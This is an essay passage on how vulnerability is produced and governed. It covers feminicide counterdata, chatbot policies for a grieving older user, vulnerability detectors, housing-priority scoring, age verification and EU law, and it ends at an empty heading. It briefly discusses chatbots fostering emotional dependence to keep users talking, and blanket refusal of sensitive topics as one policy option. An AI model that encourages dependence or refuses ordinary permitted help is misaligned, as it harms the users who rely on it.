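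The risk they acknowledge most openly is *ethics washing*, in which an organisation cites an ethical framework to look responsible without dealing with the problems it faces. The ethics codes that Washington and Kuo studied are a precedent. Those codes expressed a duty to society, but both companies and professional associations tended to write as if society consisted of their customers. A protocol that researchers fill in for themselves could also be used for ethics washing. It would be harder to abuse if the researchers had to publish their answers, or if somebody outside the team could stop the project, as the responsible official did in Amsterdam.

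The case study also doesn't describe any conversations with children or parents. Martinez Pandiani and colleagues endorse the principle that researchers should listen to their subjects before deciding what they need. A teenager who grew up on a family channel could tell the researchers which kinds of exposure had hurt. Without hearing from such people, they are guessing which of the sixteen decisions matter most.

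### Testimony and counting

A more radical objection is that nobody should need a computer to establish the harm. Martinez Pandiani and colleagues partly agree, writing that testimony should in many cases be enough to justify restricting or even abolishing a practice. They keep the option of quantifying harm because European institutions often respond only to data.

The sociologist Howard Becker's *hierarchy of credibility*, which Washington and Kuo apply to data work, is one explanation for this preference. People at the top of an institution have the right to define how things are, while those at the bottom know the system from experience, but others dismiss what they know as complaints. A computer scientist's count of a child's appearances may therefore carry more weight than the child's own account of a day's filming. When researchers supply such a count, they may help the child but also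 confirm that the child's word was not enough.

Testimony has limits too. A five-year-old can't easily testify against the parents she depends on, and accounts from a few former child stars can't establish how common their experience was. Whether testimony is enough depends on the decision. Those accounts may be enough to justify a right to have old videos deleted, which would harm nobody if the problem turned out to be rare. But a regulator deciding how many inspectors to hire needs to know how many children are involved.

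Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein had already described the general problem in *Data Feminism* (2020) as the *paradox of exposure*, in which the people who could gain most from being counted are also the people it could most endanger. A census might bring an undocumented migrant a better school for her children, but her address could also reach the immigration police. There can be too much data about a group in one place and none in another. *Data Journalism*, an essay on feminism and data, contrasts Boston, where police records showed that officers disproportionately stopped young Black men, with Mexico, where a private citizen, not the authorities, compiled the most comprehensive database of women killed because of their gender.

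D'Ignazio's later book, *Counting Feminicide* (2024), is about people like her. Feminicide is the killing of a woman or girl for reasons connected with her gender. D'Ignazio uses *missing data* for information that institutions neglect to collect despite demands for it, and *counterdata* for what citizens collect to fill the gap or challenge official figures. Her team catalogued more than 150 such projects and interviewed 35 of the groups, according to Johnson's report on one of her talks, also titled *Counting Feminicide*. Data is missing outside Latin America too. For *Public salience mobilizes nationwide responses to violence against women*, Cerqua, Letta and colleagues (2026) had to build their own database for Italy because the interior ministry does not publish its homicide records or systematically record motives.

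Counting has brought these activists credibility, and D'Ignazio told MIT News' *3 Questions* that journalists now go to them as the authorities on feminicide. Her team had imagined a system that would automatically find cases, verify them and enter them in a database, but the activists did not want it. To them, reading about each death was an act of witness and a central part of the work. They also disagreed about what counts as feminicide, so a person had to make the final decision. The team instead built two less ambitious tools, which Yuce (2026) describes in a review of the book. One highlights and collects news reports in a web browser, and the other emails activists about possible new cases.

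Including a person's photograph can have opposite effects in the two settings. A school nurse in Texas who runs a database called Women Count USA spends hours looking for a photograph of each victim, so that the woman is more than a row in a table. In a study of family vlogs, a photograph of a child would expose a living person who has to grow up with it. The researchers' experience also differs. One of the researchers behind *Reimagining Data Work* (2026), which continues the feminicide project, has monitored such killings in Uruguay for over ten years. As far as the vlog paper's account of its authors shows, nobody in that project had been a child on a family channel.

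Counterdata can also expose the people it is meant to protect. For example, a murdered woman's relatives may not want her name on a map. Some activists refuse to turn certain things into data. Yuce notes that this refusal can protect people from surveillance but conflicts with their need for recognition from courts and ministries, which work with documents and numbers. The book does not resolve this conflict.

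Martinez Pandiani and colleagues describe their case as the reverse of D'Ignazio's because billions of pieces of data about children on video platforms already exist. The pictures exist, but the facts that matter most for a claim about child labour are missing. An edited video doesn't show how long filming took, whether the child asked to stop, or who kept the money. Wei and colleagues concede that they could not measure exploitation directly because it happens off camera. A regulator could require parents to log filming hours and platforms to disclose what they pay each channel. Those records would also be data about the family, and parents could falsify the hours, but the records would be more direct evidence of labour than 90,000 judgements about whether a child is in the picture.

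## Should a system try to detect who is vulnerable?

Researchers can stop a project before they collect any data, but a company that runs a chatbot already has its users' conversations, some of which show that a user is in trouble. The company has to decide whether to look for these users and what to do when it finds one.

In *Situating Vulnerability*, Hanhui Xu and colleagues give the example of a 78-year-old user who lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse. Suppose she talks to a chatbot every evening. Over three months the conversations have grown from ten minutes to two hours, and she has given up her Thursday card game. One night she writes that she can't see the point of taking her heart tablets any more.

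### Four policies for one user

The company could restrict everyone by making the chatbot refuse sensitive subjects and drop its warm phrasing. It could restrict only listed groups, such as minors and older people. It could make the chatbot respond to the situation, such as the remark about the tablets, no matter who the user is. Or it could change the design for everyone, for example by no longer rewarding long conversations in training and having the chatbot suggest a break after an hour.

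| Policy | What the company must know about her | Her remark about the tablets | The lengthening evenings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict everyone | Nothing | The chatbot declines to discuss it, and perhaps gives a helpline number | They may continue with a colder chatbot, or with a different one |
| Restrict listed groups | Her age, and perhaps her illness and bereavement | The answer depends on the rule for her group | The company can limit them because she is 78 |
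| Respond to the situation | What she writes tonight and, for slow changes, what she wrote in earlier months | The chatbot asks what she means and urges her to ring her doctor | The chatbot can react only if it has a record of them |
| Change the design for all | Nothing | No effect | They get shorter, for her and for everybody else |

Refusing to talk is a poor response to someone who may have told nobody else. Xu and colleagues add that turning people away from a chatbot doesn't lead them to human company. Some will move to models they can run without a company's safeguards, where nobody can see what happens to them. This is plausible, but the paper has no figures for it.

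Rules for listed groups conflict in the woman's case because she belongs to several groups. If the strictest rule always applies, she loses another feature of the chatbot with each new misfortune. If the first matching rule applies, her treatment depends on the order in which a programmer listed the rules. A widower of 55 with the same habits and thoughts might match no rule.

A chatbot that responds to the situation can misread it. The user may have agreed with her doctor to stop taking her tablets, or she may feel desperate and write only about the weather. Changing the design avoids such guesses, but it does nothing about a sudden danger, and it interrupts people who enjoy long conversations without harm. It may also make people use the product less, which gives the company a reason to prefer one of the other policies.

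A company doesn't have to choose only one remedy. Changing the design is better for the lengthening evenings because it requires no information about her. For the tablets, something has to react to what she wrote.

### Vulnerability situations

Xu and colleagues want companies to govern chatbots by the *vulnerability situation* instead of the vulnerable group. A vulnerability situation is a combination of four elements that makes a caring reply more likely to do serious harm. The first is the user's condition, here grief and heart disease. The second is the content of the conversation, such as the remark about the tablets. The third is the relational dynamic, the pattern that builds up over time, here more hours with the chatbot and fewer with other people. The fourth is the institutional and technical context, which includes the chatbot's memory, its constant availability, the company's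 wish to keep her talking, and whether any human monitors the exchange.

The combination of a person's situation, their request and the system's answer matters more than any one of these. A grieving woman who asks for a soup recipe is in little danger from the answer. This view applies the idea that vulnerability is produced to a single conversation, and its reason for being wary of labels comes from Luna's account of vulnerability as layers.

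The paper distinguishes five types of situation by what is at stake and how kindness can go wrong.

| Situation | How a caring reply can do harm | What the chatbot should do |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Comfort delays a call for help | Interrupt and give emergency contacts if the danger is immediate |
| Emotional | Mirroring and endless reassurance intensify the distress | Acknowledge the feeling, then limit the intensity and length of the exchange |
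| Cognitive | The user takes agreement as evidence | State uncertainty, separate feelings from facts and suggest ways to check |
| Autonomy | Decisions gradually pass to the chatbot | Show the alternatives and help the user to reason |
| Relational | The chatbot becomes easier company than people | Avoid endearments and claims of a special bond, and encourage other contacts |

The woman is in at least three of these situations at once. Xu and colleagues would prioritize by urgency, so the tablets come before the card game. They also warn against treating a long illness as a permanent emergency. If she asked on an ordinary evening how to cut down on salt, she would need a useful answer, and a helpline number would be insulting.

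Seven principles govern the response. Four are familiar from medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, justice and autonomy. The paper adds respect, which includes treating a user's account of her own life as evidence rather than a symptom. It also adds promoting ties with other people and giving extra protection to groups whose risk is structurally higher.

These principles can conflict. A competent adult has the right to refuse medicine, so respecting her autonomy could mean accepting her decision about the tablets, while avoiding harm would mean having the chatbot press her to take them. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is not a decision procedure and leave such conflicts to judgement. Two companies could therefore adopt the framework sincerely and still program opposite responses.

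The framework still uses group membership as a *prior*, meaning what one believes before seeing the evidence. Suppose that one in 1,000 younger users and one in 200 users over 75 are in danger on a given night. Suppose also that a vague remark about tablets is 50 times as common among people in danger as among others. After such a remark, the chance of danger is about 5% for a younger user and 20% for an older one. If the chatbot asks a follow-up question whenever the chance exceeds 10%, it asks only the older user. If a plain threat is 1,000 times as common among people in danger, the chances after one are 50% and 83%, and the chatbot asks both. Age therefore affects the decision when a remark is ambiguous, but a clear remark leads to a question at either age. Under a rule based on age alone, the company would restrict the older user whatever she wrote.

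### Does reading a situation avoid profiling?

Xu and colleagues set four limits on what a chatbot may infer. It should infer no more than the response requires. For example, it can decline to confirm a user's belief that the neighbours are spying without deciding that the user is psychotic. Its assessments should expire when the situation ends, and users should be able to dispute them. A more intrusive response should be justified by a more serious danger and be reversible if possible.

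The rule about expiry is hard to reconcile with the relational situation, in which the chatbot should notice when a user's social life shrinks. To notice that the woman has dropped her card game, the chatbot needs a record that she used to play. A company could keep the conversations and delete each assessment, which would at least keep a tag such as "isolated" out of other products. But anyone who obtained the conversations, such as a thief or a marketing department, could recreate the tag in a few seconds.

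The company could use cruder information instead. A timer can detect two hours of conversation without interpreting what was said, and a reminder based on it doesn't depend on whether she is lonely. But the timer would miss a lot, including the card game.

Rules that protect vulnerable people can also give companies a reason to look for them. *The DFA Vulnerability Paradox* (Centre for Information Policy Leadership, 2026) makes this argument about the proposed Digital Fairness Act. A firm that must not expose people to offers that exploit their vulnerability may collect and infer more sensitive data to find out who is vulnerable and when, since vulnerability varies with health, money and mood. The centre is a company-funded think tank, so its members would benefit from a narrower law. Its argument is still good, and its proposal to define and forbid unfair practices fits the production view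 rather well.

Assessing a user's situation can be less intrusive than keeping a list of vulnerable users if the assessment stays within the conversation and is used only to improve the reply. It becomes profiling once the company stores the assessment or uses it for something else. This design is so far only a proposal, and Xu and colleagues tested no chatbots. They describe their framework as normative and say that it demands more than current systems reliably deliver.

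A trial would have to count false alarms as well as missed dangers. If one conversation in 10,000 involves immediate danger, a detector that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will produce over 100 false alarms for each real case it catches. That would be tolerable if the chatbot only asked, "Have you told your doctor?", but not if the company sent an ambulance each time.

### Building a detector to catch other detectors

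A model can learn to recognise vulnerable people without anyone intending it. Strümke and Slavkovik (2022), in *Explainability for Identification of Vulnerable Groups in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a model that predicts who will buy a product and in effect picks out people with an impulse control disorder. They propose to catch it with a second model, trained on purpose to recognise the disorder. An auditor runs both on the same users. If A is the deliberate detector and B the commercial model, B passes when

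P(B flags a user | A flags the user) ≤ ε

where ε is a small tolerance. The auditor needs only the outputs of the two models, not anyone's diagnosis, though somebody must have used diagnoses to train A.

Strümke and Slavkovik describe this as a test of whether the models are independent, but it isn't quite that. Two models are independent if B flags the people whom A flags as often as it flags everyone else, and that share need not be small. Suppose a coffee company's model picks 60% of all users as likely buyers. It will pick about 60% of those with the disorder even if it has learned nothing about them, and it will fail the test. Another model might pick 2% of all users and 8% of those with the disorder. With a tolerance of 10% it passes, although it picks them four times as often as it picks users in general. Dividing the share by B's overall rate would fix both problems:

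ratio = P(B flags a user | A flags the user) ÷ P(B flags a user)

The coffee model would score 1 and the other model 4. A high ratio would justify an investigation but would not prove harm, because people with the disorder may also buy more of things that are good for them.

In their later paper, Strümke and colleagues add other checks. An auditor can check whether the training data contains enough information to reveal the condition, since no model can infer it otherwise. A psychologist can check whether the model relies heavily on known signs of the condition, such as irregular sleep. The auditor can also examine whether a neural network's internal activity separates people with the condition from people without it. The paper treats such a separation as a sign that the model uses the information, but a network can contain information that doesn't affect its output. To test whether the model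 uses it, the auditor would have to remove the information and see whether the recommendations change.

Ordinary group fairness tests don't solve this problem. The law specifies the protected attributes, but no agreed set of data features defines low impulse control, and a person may have it only at times. Strümke and colleagues also doubt that the usual corrections would work if a large share of the people an advertiser reaches are vulnerable, because those corrections are meant for small differences.

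A system that detects vulnerable people is itself dangerous. Both papers mention a leaked Facebook document, which The Australian reported on in 2017, about identifying when users as young as 14 felt "worthless" or "insecure" or needed a confidence boost. Facebook replied that it did not offer tools to target people by their emotional state. The company also had tools to identify users at risk of suicide. Much the same inference can lead a counsellor to message a teenager or a company to show them a diet advertisement, depending on who receives the result and what they are allowed to do with it.

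Strümke and Slavkovik conclude that researchers should build these "uncomfortable and controversial" models because hidden models pose the greater risk. They leave open who should hold the models. Strümke and colleagues consider a real dataset of vulnerable people too risky to create and suggest artificial data based on psychologists' descriptions. Such data would contain the signs that psychologists already know, while a commercial model may detect others.

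A regulator could reduce the danger by running the detector on the platform's computers, on a sample of users, and collecting only totals, much as journalists did with Amsterdam's welfare records. The law would have to bar the platform from keeping the detector. Neither paper reports a test on a commercial system, and Strümke and colleagues accept that only public authorities can demand access to one.

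### Scoring vulnerability to ration housing

American homelessness services have tried to measure vulnerability on a large scale. They have far fewer subsidised homes than people who need them, and the federal government requires the areas it funds to have a common procedure for deciding whom to help first. From 2013 many areas used the Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT). The consultancy OrgCode and the non-profit Community Solutions created it, drawing partly on research into which homeless people in Boston were most likely to die.

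A worker asked short questions and added up the points. In the second version for single adults, the maximum was 17. A score of 0 to 3 meant no housing help, 4 to 7 pointed towards temporary help with rent, and 8 or more towards permanent housing with support services. Anyone aged 60 or over got a point, as did anyone who had dealt with emergency rooms, ambulances, the police and similar services at least four times in six months. Other questions concerned violence, drug use, illness and self-harm.

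A chatbot user classed as vulnerable could lose features, but a high score on this assessment could help someone get a home, so the people at risk were those who scored too low. In 2019 Wilkey and colleagues at C4 Innovations, a research and training organisation, analysed assessments from communities in Oregon, Virginia and Washington. People of colour scored lower on average than white people and were less likely to qualify for permanent supportive housing. Race predicted the answers on most parts of the questionnaire.

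The scores alone can't establish that people of colour were equally vulnerable, but there are good reasons to suspect the questions. Giving a point for frequent hospital visits favours people who trust hospitals enough to go. People also had to tell a stranger, often at a first meeting, about drug use or a suicide attempt. Someone who feared that the answer would reach the police or a child welfare office had good reason to say no, which scored zero.

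Brown and colleagues (2018) also found problems with the questionnaire's reliability in a Midwestern county. Its total score did not predict who would return to homeless services, but the type of housing people received did. This seems to support the production view, though scores influenced who got which housing, so the effects of score and housing are hard to separate.

OrgCode announced in early 2021 that it would phase the tool out. Criticism of the racial disparities had grown, and OrgCode also complained that communities were using a quick triage questionnaire to make the final decision about who got a home. No single tool replaced it. In Los Angeles, university researchers worked on a new questionnaire with caseworkers and people who had been homeless. Allegheny County, which already scored families for its child-abuse hotline, had switched in 2020 to a model that uses the county's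 records. The model predicts whether a person who stays homeless will go to jail, enter hospital for mental illness or make frequent emergency visits within a year.

With the county's model, people don't have to describe the worst things that have happened to them. But it has the same weakness as the family score, because a sick man who avoids hospitals leaves few records and may look safe. With 100 homes for 1,000 people, 900 will go without, whichever method the county uses. A supporter of the production view would rightly start with the shortage, but until it ends someone has to decide who gets the next home, and a lottery wouldn't account for some people dying sooner than others.

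### Minors and age checks

Children are the hardest case for the production view because their judgement is immature whatever platforms do. Xu and colleagues generally distrust lists of vulnerable groups but make an exception for minors. They worry less about one conversation that goes wrong than about thousands of ordinary ones that teach a child what a relationship is before the child can question it. That harm may leave no sign in anything the child writes. If so, no remark would shift the odds in the earlier calculation. Age would be the only information left, and the prior would work just like a fixed rule.

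The production view is consistent with this, since the arrangement still determines how much a child's immaturity harms them. But a company that wants to change the arrangement only for children has to know which users are children, and even a fact as well documented as age is hard to check online.

OpenAI automatically moves users to a separate version of ChatGPT if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18, according to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). In this version, the chatbot should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. When the system is unsure of a user's age, it treats them as a minor. OpenAI justifies this policy in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) by ranking teenagers' safety above privacy and freedom.

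ChatGPT's age detection makes mistakes in both directions. Keegan, in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the system took minors for adults about 12% of the time, though that figure may have changed since. Adults also end up in the teen version, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that the outside firm that checks their age may ask for an official document or a selfie video.

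Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 100,000 are minors. If it misses 12% of the minors, it treats 12,000 of them as adults. If it also misjudges 5% of the adults, an invented figure, it puts 45,000 adults in the teen version, where they make up about a third of users. The company can catch more minors by lowering its threshold, but then more adults have to prove their age. One check is also not always enough. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that a new prediction can move an account that previously had the adult version. Users can dispute the result, as Xu and colleagues would want, but only by handing over more data.

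That data can leak. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that hackers had broken into a contractor's system and might have obtained photographs of identity documents that about 70,000 users had sent in to appeal decisions about their age. This is a simple case of pathogenic vulnerability, because the contractor would not have had the documents without the age check.

Many of the protections in the teen version would also suit the grieving 78-year-old, who could just as easily become dependent on a chatbot that talks as if it missed her. If OpenAI applied those rules to everybody, mistakes about age would matter less, and it could reserve identity checks for content only adults should get, such as erotica. Some adults would lose a companion they value, which is a real drawback, but they could at least see the rule and argue about it, which is difficult with a prediction about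 oneself.

Australia has gone further. Since 10 December 2025, it has required major social media companies to take reasonable steps to prevent people under 16 from having accounts. Children and parents face no penalty, but companies can be fined up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, a maximum the government plans to double, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026).

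The number of closed accounts doesn't show how many children have left the platforms. Platforms in Australia had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*. Meta alone counts 1,536,000 on Facebook and Instagram in the first year, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). But Australia has only about two and a half million children aged 8 to 15, so many must have had several accounts, and a child who loses one can open another.

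Surveys of the children are more informative. The eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026), the online safety regulator's first evaluation, compares answers from just before the rule began with those from about three months after.

| Children aged 10 to 15 | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a social media platform, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
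| Had parents who were unaware of their recent social media use | 23.3% | 33.3% |

The last row describes the parents' answers. It is worrying because a child whose parents don't know she is on TikTok will find it harder to tell them about something that happened there. Children also used messaging services and online games more often, which somewhat supports the idea that restrictions move people elsewhere.

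The most common reason children gave for still having an account was that the platform had not asked them to confirm their age (50.2%). Children also said that the platform had estimated their age wrongly (18.2%) or that they had listed themselves as 16 or older (37.1%). So the weak results mostly reflect checks that companies did not carry out, and better enforcement might improve them. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) describes a smaller study of 408 adolescents, which also found that more than 85% of under-16s were still using restricted platforms. Between 15% and 19% of the adolescents used a fake account. Daily use fell slightly among those aged 14 and 15 but rose among those over 16, so the rule may have had a little more effect than the fall alone suggests.

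Most children told the eSafety Commissioner that their wellbeing had changed little or not at all. This is weak evidence about whether social media harms them, because the share with an account fell by only about ten percentage points. If losing an account did as much good as leaving Facebook did for American adults (about 0.09 standard deviations), the average child's wellbeing would rise by less than 0.01 standard deviations. A follow-up survey of around 1,000 parents and children could not detect a change that small.

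The rule also does not change how the platforms are designed. A girl can open an account on her sixteenth birthday and get the same recommendation system that the government thought too dangerous for her the day before. A rule about the design could also protect her after she turns sixteen, and would not require anyone to check her age.

The Australian rule took effect across the country on the same day, so researchers have no region without it to use for comparison. Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye have moved towards similar laws. If one of them introduced its law region by region, researchers could study its effects as they studied Facebook's spread from college to college in the United States.

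## How does the law define vulnerability?

Australia's rule depends only on a person's date of birth. European law has no single test. Some of its provisions apply because of who a person is, some because of the power another party has over them, and some because of how a service works, whoever uses it. The table sorts the main provisions now in force. A recital is an introductory paragraph that explains a law but is not binding by itself.

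| Focus | Provision | Operative words | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, Article 5(3) | "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity" | A court judges the practice by its effect on the average member of the group |
| Person | AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | "their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation" | A ban on exploiting the vulnerability |
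| Person | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), recital 75 | "vulnerable natural persons, in particular of children" | Processing their data counts as a risk |
| Relation | Guidelines on impact assessments under the GDPR | "increased power imbalance between the data subjects and the data controller" | A sign that the organisation must assess the risks first |
| Relation | AI Act, Article 7(2)(h) | "in a vulnerable position in relation to the deployer" | A reason for the Commission to add a use of AI to the high-risk list |
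| Design | Digital Services Act, Article 34 | "stemming from the design or functioning of their service" | The largest platforms must assess the risk |
| Design | Digital Services Act, Article 35 | "adapting the design, features or functioning of their services" | The same platforms must reduce the risk |

The outright ban in the table depends on facts about the person, whereas the provisions about power and design mostly require an organisation to examine itself.

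### Listed groups in consumer law and the AI Act

Courts normally judge a sales practice by its likely effect on the *average consumer*, an imaginary shopper who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Under Article 5(3) of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a court considers the average member of a vulnerable group instead, but only if the practice is likely to distort only that group's decisions, the group is clearly identifiable, and the trader could have foreseen the effect.

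These conditions fit a misleading advertisement for hearing aids better than the loan advertisements. A platform can easily identify people in rent arrears once it has inferred who they are, but a judge or consumer organisation sees no identifiable group. The Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive treats the list of characteristics as open and accepts that vulnerability can depend on context, but courts may disagree because the guidance does not bind them.

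Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, forbids AI systems that exploit a listed vulnerability if they distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The company need not intend the distortion, because the article covers an "effect" as well as an "objective". The ban could therefore apply to an advertising system built only to predict clicks.

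The AI Act's list includes "a specific social or economic situation", which makes it broader than the list in consumer law. Under the Commission's February 2025 guidelines, this mainly covers lasting circumstances, but temporary ones such as unemployment or heavy debt can also qualify. One example in the guidelines is an algorithm that targets desperate people in poor postcodes with predatory financial products. The woman in arrears therefore has a better claim to protection under the AI Act than under the current consumer directive, though someone would still have to show that the system exploited her situation and that the harm was significant.

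Loneliness does not count as a social or economic situation under the guidelines, since anybody can be lonely. If a chatbot exploited the grieving 78-year-old from the last section, the ban could apply because of her age, but it would not protect a 55-year-old widower who had the same conversations. He would have to rely on the neighbouring ban on manipulative and deceptive techniques, which is not limited to listed groups but requires proof that such a technique was used.

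### Power in data protection law

The GDPR's articles do not define a vulnerable person. The fullest explanation is in guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2017. The guidelines concern *data protection impact assessments*, which an organisation must carry out before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. They list nine signs of high risk, and an organisation that finds two of them should normally carry out an assessment.

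One of the nine signs is that the data concerns vulnerable people. The authorities give imbalance of power as the reason, because someone in a weak position may be unable to refuse, object or use their other rights. They list children, asylum seekers, patients, elderly people, employees and anyone else whose relationship with the organisation is unequal. A healthy accountant of forty is vulnerable under these guidelines if her employer wants to record her keystrokes, since refusing could cost her the job, although she would not be vulnerable under Article 5(3) of the consumer directive.

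Read literally, the last item covers nearly everyone. A large platform holds far more information about any user than the user has about the platform, and a warning sign that is always present does not help an organisation tell dangerous projects from ordinary ones. Malgieri and Niklas (2020) address this difficulty by using Luna's layers to interpret the GDPR. They describe two tensions in how lawyers use the concept of vulnerability. The first is whether everyone is vulnerable or only some people are. The second is whether vulnerability arises during data processing, as when someone cannot understand a consent request, or afterwards, as a result of it.

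If vulnerability has layers, a lawyer can treat everyone as vulnerable and still recognise that some people are more vulnerable than others. All users of the advertising platform have one layer, because they cannot see what it infers about them. The woman has another because she is short of money, and perhaps a third if she clicked "accept" late at night while looking for help with the rent. The loan adds a further layer after the data processing. Malgieri and Niklas argue that this approach suits the GDPR because the regulation already requires more care where the risk is greater. They apply it to consent, impact assessments, the work of data protection authorities and people's right to a say in how others use their data. The GDPR is weak on this last point, since an organisation has to seek the views of the people concerned only "where appropriate".

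Malgieri's book *Vulnerability and Data Protection Law* (2023) extends the layered reading to the whole regulation and includes vulnerabilities that data processing itself causes. This reading is close to the production view and requires no new legislation. But it is a scholar's interpretation, and the company whose system may be harmful carries out the impact assessment and usually doesn't have to publish it. The company can avoid collecting more data for the assessment by considering the layers that a product's typical users are likely to have, instead of looking up individuals.

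### Groups before the human rights court

The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against states and is not part of the European Union, explicitly treats some groups as vulnerable. In *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007), eighteen Roma pupils complained that the authorities had sent them to special schools for children with learning difficulties, partly on the basis of psychological tests. Figures from the city of Ostrava indicated that a Roma child there was 27 times as likely as another child to be in such a school. Calculating that ratio required recording which children were Roma. The Court said that their history had made Roma a disadvantaged and vulnerable minority, and it found discrimination.

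Peroni and Timmer (2013) examined such judgments in *Vulnerable Groups* and found that the Court usually traces a group's vulnerability to prejudice, stigma or deprivation, not to anything wrong with its members. When the Court considers a group vulnerable, states may have to do more for it and have less latitude to restrict its rights. Peroni and Timmer welcome this but warn that the label can stereotype people and present them as helpless.

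A case about voting shows how the Court can avoid that. Hungary automatically took the vote from everyone under guardianship, including Alajos Kiss, a man with manic depression. In 2010 the Court held that because people with mental disabilities were a vulnerable group who had suffered considerable discrimination, the state could not disenfranchise them all without examining individual cases.

The judges sometimes disagree about which groups are vulnerable. When the Court called asylum seekers a vulnerable group in *M.S.S. v. Belgium and Greece* (2011), Judge András Sajó objected that they are a varied population without the shared history of prejudice that had justified the label for others. Their vulnerability is easier to explain if we see vulnerability as produced by a person's circumstances. The applicant had spent months sleeping in a park in Athens while depending on the Greek state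 for food, shelter and a decision on his asylum claim. That explanation would apply to anyone in his position, whatever their group.

### Risks that come from the design

Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union. At least once a year, these companies must assess the serious risks their services create, including risks to consumer protection, to minors and to people's physical and mental well-being. They must consider how their recommendation and advertising systems contribute to those risks, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks.

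This is the closest that European law in force comes to the production view. An investigator can start from the advertising system without first deciding whether people in arrears are a vulnerable group. The Commission's preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements concern duties of this kind. But the articles leave much of the judgement to the company, which assesses its own service and proposes its own remedies. They do not apply to the lender, or to a smaller app that uses the same techniques. In their policy brief for DSA Observatory, Albert, Sax and Helberger consider the act's scope and enforcement insufficient to prevent harm from design.

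### Article by article through the Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It would also add nearly twenty specific duties, and breaching any of them would automatically count as unfair. The explanatory memorandum still refers to "children and other vulnerable groups", but the articles describe vulnerability in more varied ways.

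| Article | Rule | What matters about the consumer |
|---|---|---|
| 5(3) | Courts judge some practices from the position of vulnerable consumers | Disability, age, credulity or a grave misfortune or circumstance |
| 10 | No online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate | Nothing |
| 12 | No advertising based on profiling in two situations | Being a minor, or the use of specially protected data |
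| 13 | No personalised prices based on profiling that are likely to cause harm | Being a minor or vulnerable |
| 17 | Consumers can turn off addictive features | Nothing |

Scholars and campaigners read the new Article 5(3) differently. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) interprets it as recognising that vulnerability can result from personal circumstances and is not only a matter of categories such as age. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), discusses vulnerability in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) under the heading "Apparently, being vulnerable is no longer enough", and points out that tiredness, loneliness or worry about money can change how somebody responds to a sales pitch.

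The wording supports both readings. The article adds circumstances, but only those grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog traces the phrase to Article 9(c) of the present directive, where it describes a trader behaving aggressively by exploiting somebody's misfortune. It fits a salesman who calls on a widow the day after the funeral much better than a shopping app that has learned that a customer buys more after midnight, because being tired isn't a misfortune.

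The woman with four months of unpaid rent might meet the test, but she could fail it if she understands the loan perfectly and takes it because the alternative is eviction. Her judgment would be unimpaired, although she would have very little choice. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 is broader. It includes "the circumstances they are in" among the things that can make consumers vulnerable, and it doesn't require those circumstances to be grave.

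Article 10 forbids traders to build or run an online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise distort their economic behaviour. The Digital Services Act has a similar rule, but it applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that consumer or data protection law already covers. A new blacklist contains ten practices that would be illegal in all circumstances, including fake notifications, needlessly complicated ways to refuse, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. An inspector who found one of these on a lender's website would not have to prove that anyone was vulnerable or was affected by it.

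The Commission could add to this blacklist without a new law. Sibony and colleagues welcome this power and want the Commission to have it for the rest of the blacklist too, which also covers shops and doorstep selling. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, there will probably be a legal dispute over this power, because the EU's treaties let only Parliament and the Council decide the essential elements of a law, and a new total ban may be an essential element.

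Articles 12 and 13 focus on the person again. The advertising rule takes bans that already apply to online platforms and extends them to other traders. It would not stop a lender from targeting ads at somebody based only on an inference that they are in debt. Targeting somebody based on an inference that they are depressed would probably break the rule, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data can be specially protected even if it reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly.

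The rule on pricing could help the woman in arrears more, because it protects vulnerable adults as well as minors. A lender's software might charge her a higher rate than other borrowers with the same risk of default, because people who search for help with arrears rarely compare offers. This looks like the harmful pricing that Article 13 forbids, but the ban applies only if the lender knows "with reasonable certainty" that she is vulnerable. If the software has only learned that certain searches go with certain prices, it may be that nobody at the company knows anything about her, and the lender can argue that it did not break the rule.

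Both articles state that traders need not process additional data to find out whether someone is a minor or vulnerable. This protects privacy, but combined with the knowledge requirement, it gives traders a reason not to examine what their models do. A ban on setting prices by a customer's predicted reluctance to shop around would avoid this problem, because an inspector could test the model without having to establish what the trader knew.

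The proposal keeps an existing exception that lets member states set stricter rules on financial services than EU law does. A national parliament could therefore forbid lenders to target people in arrears even if the Digital Fairness Act did not.

### An off switch for addictive features

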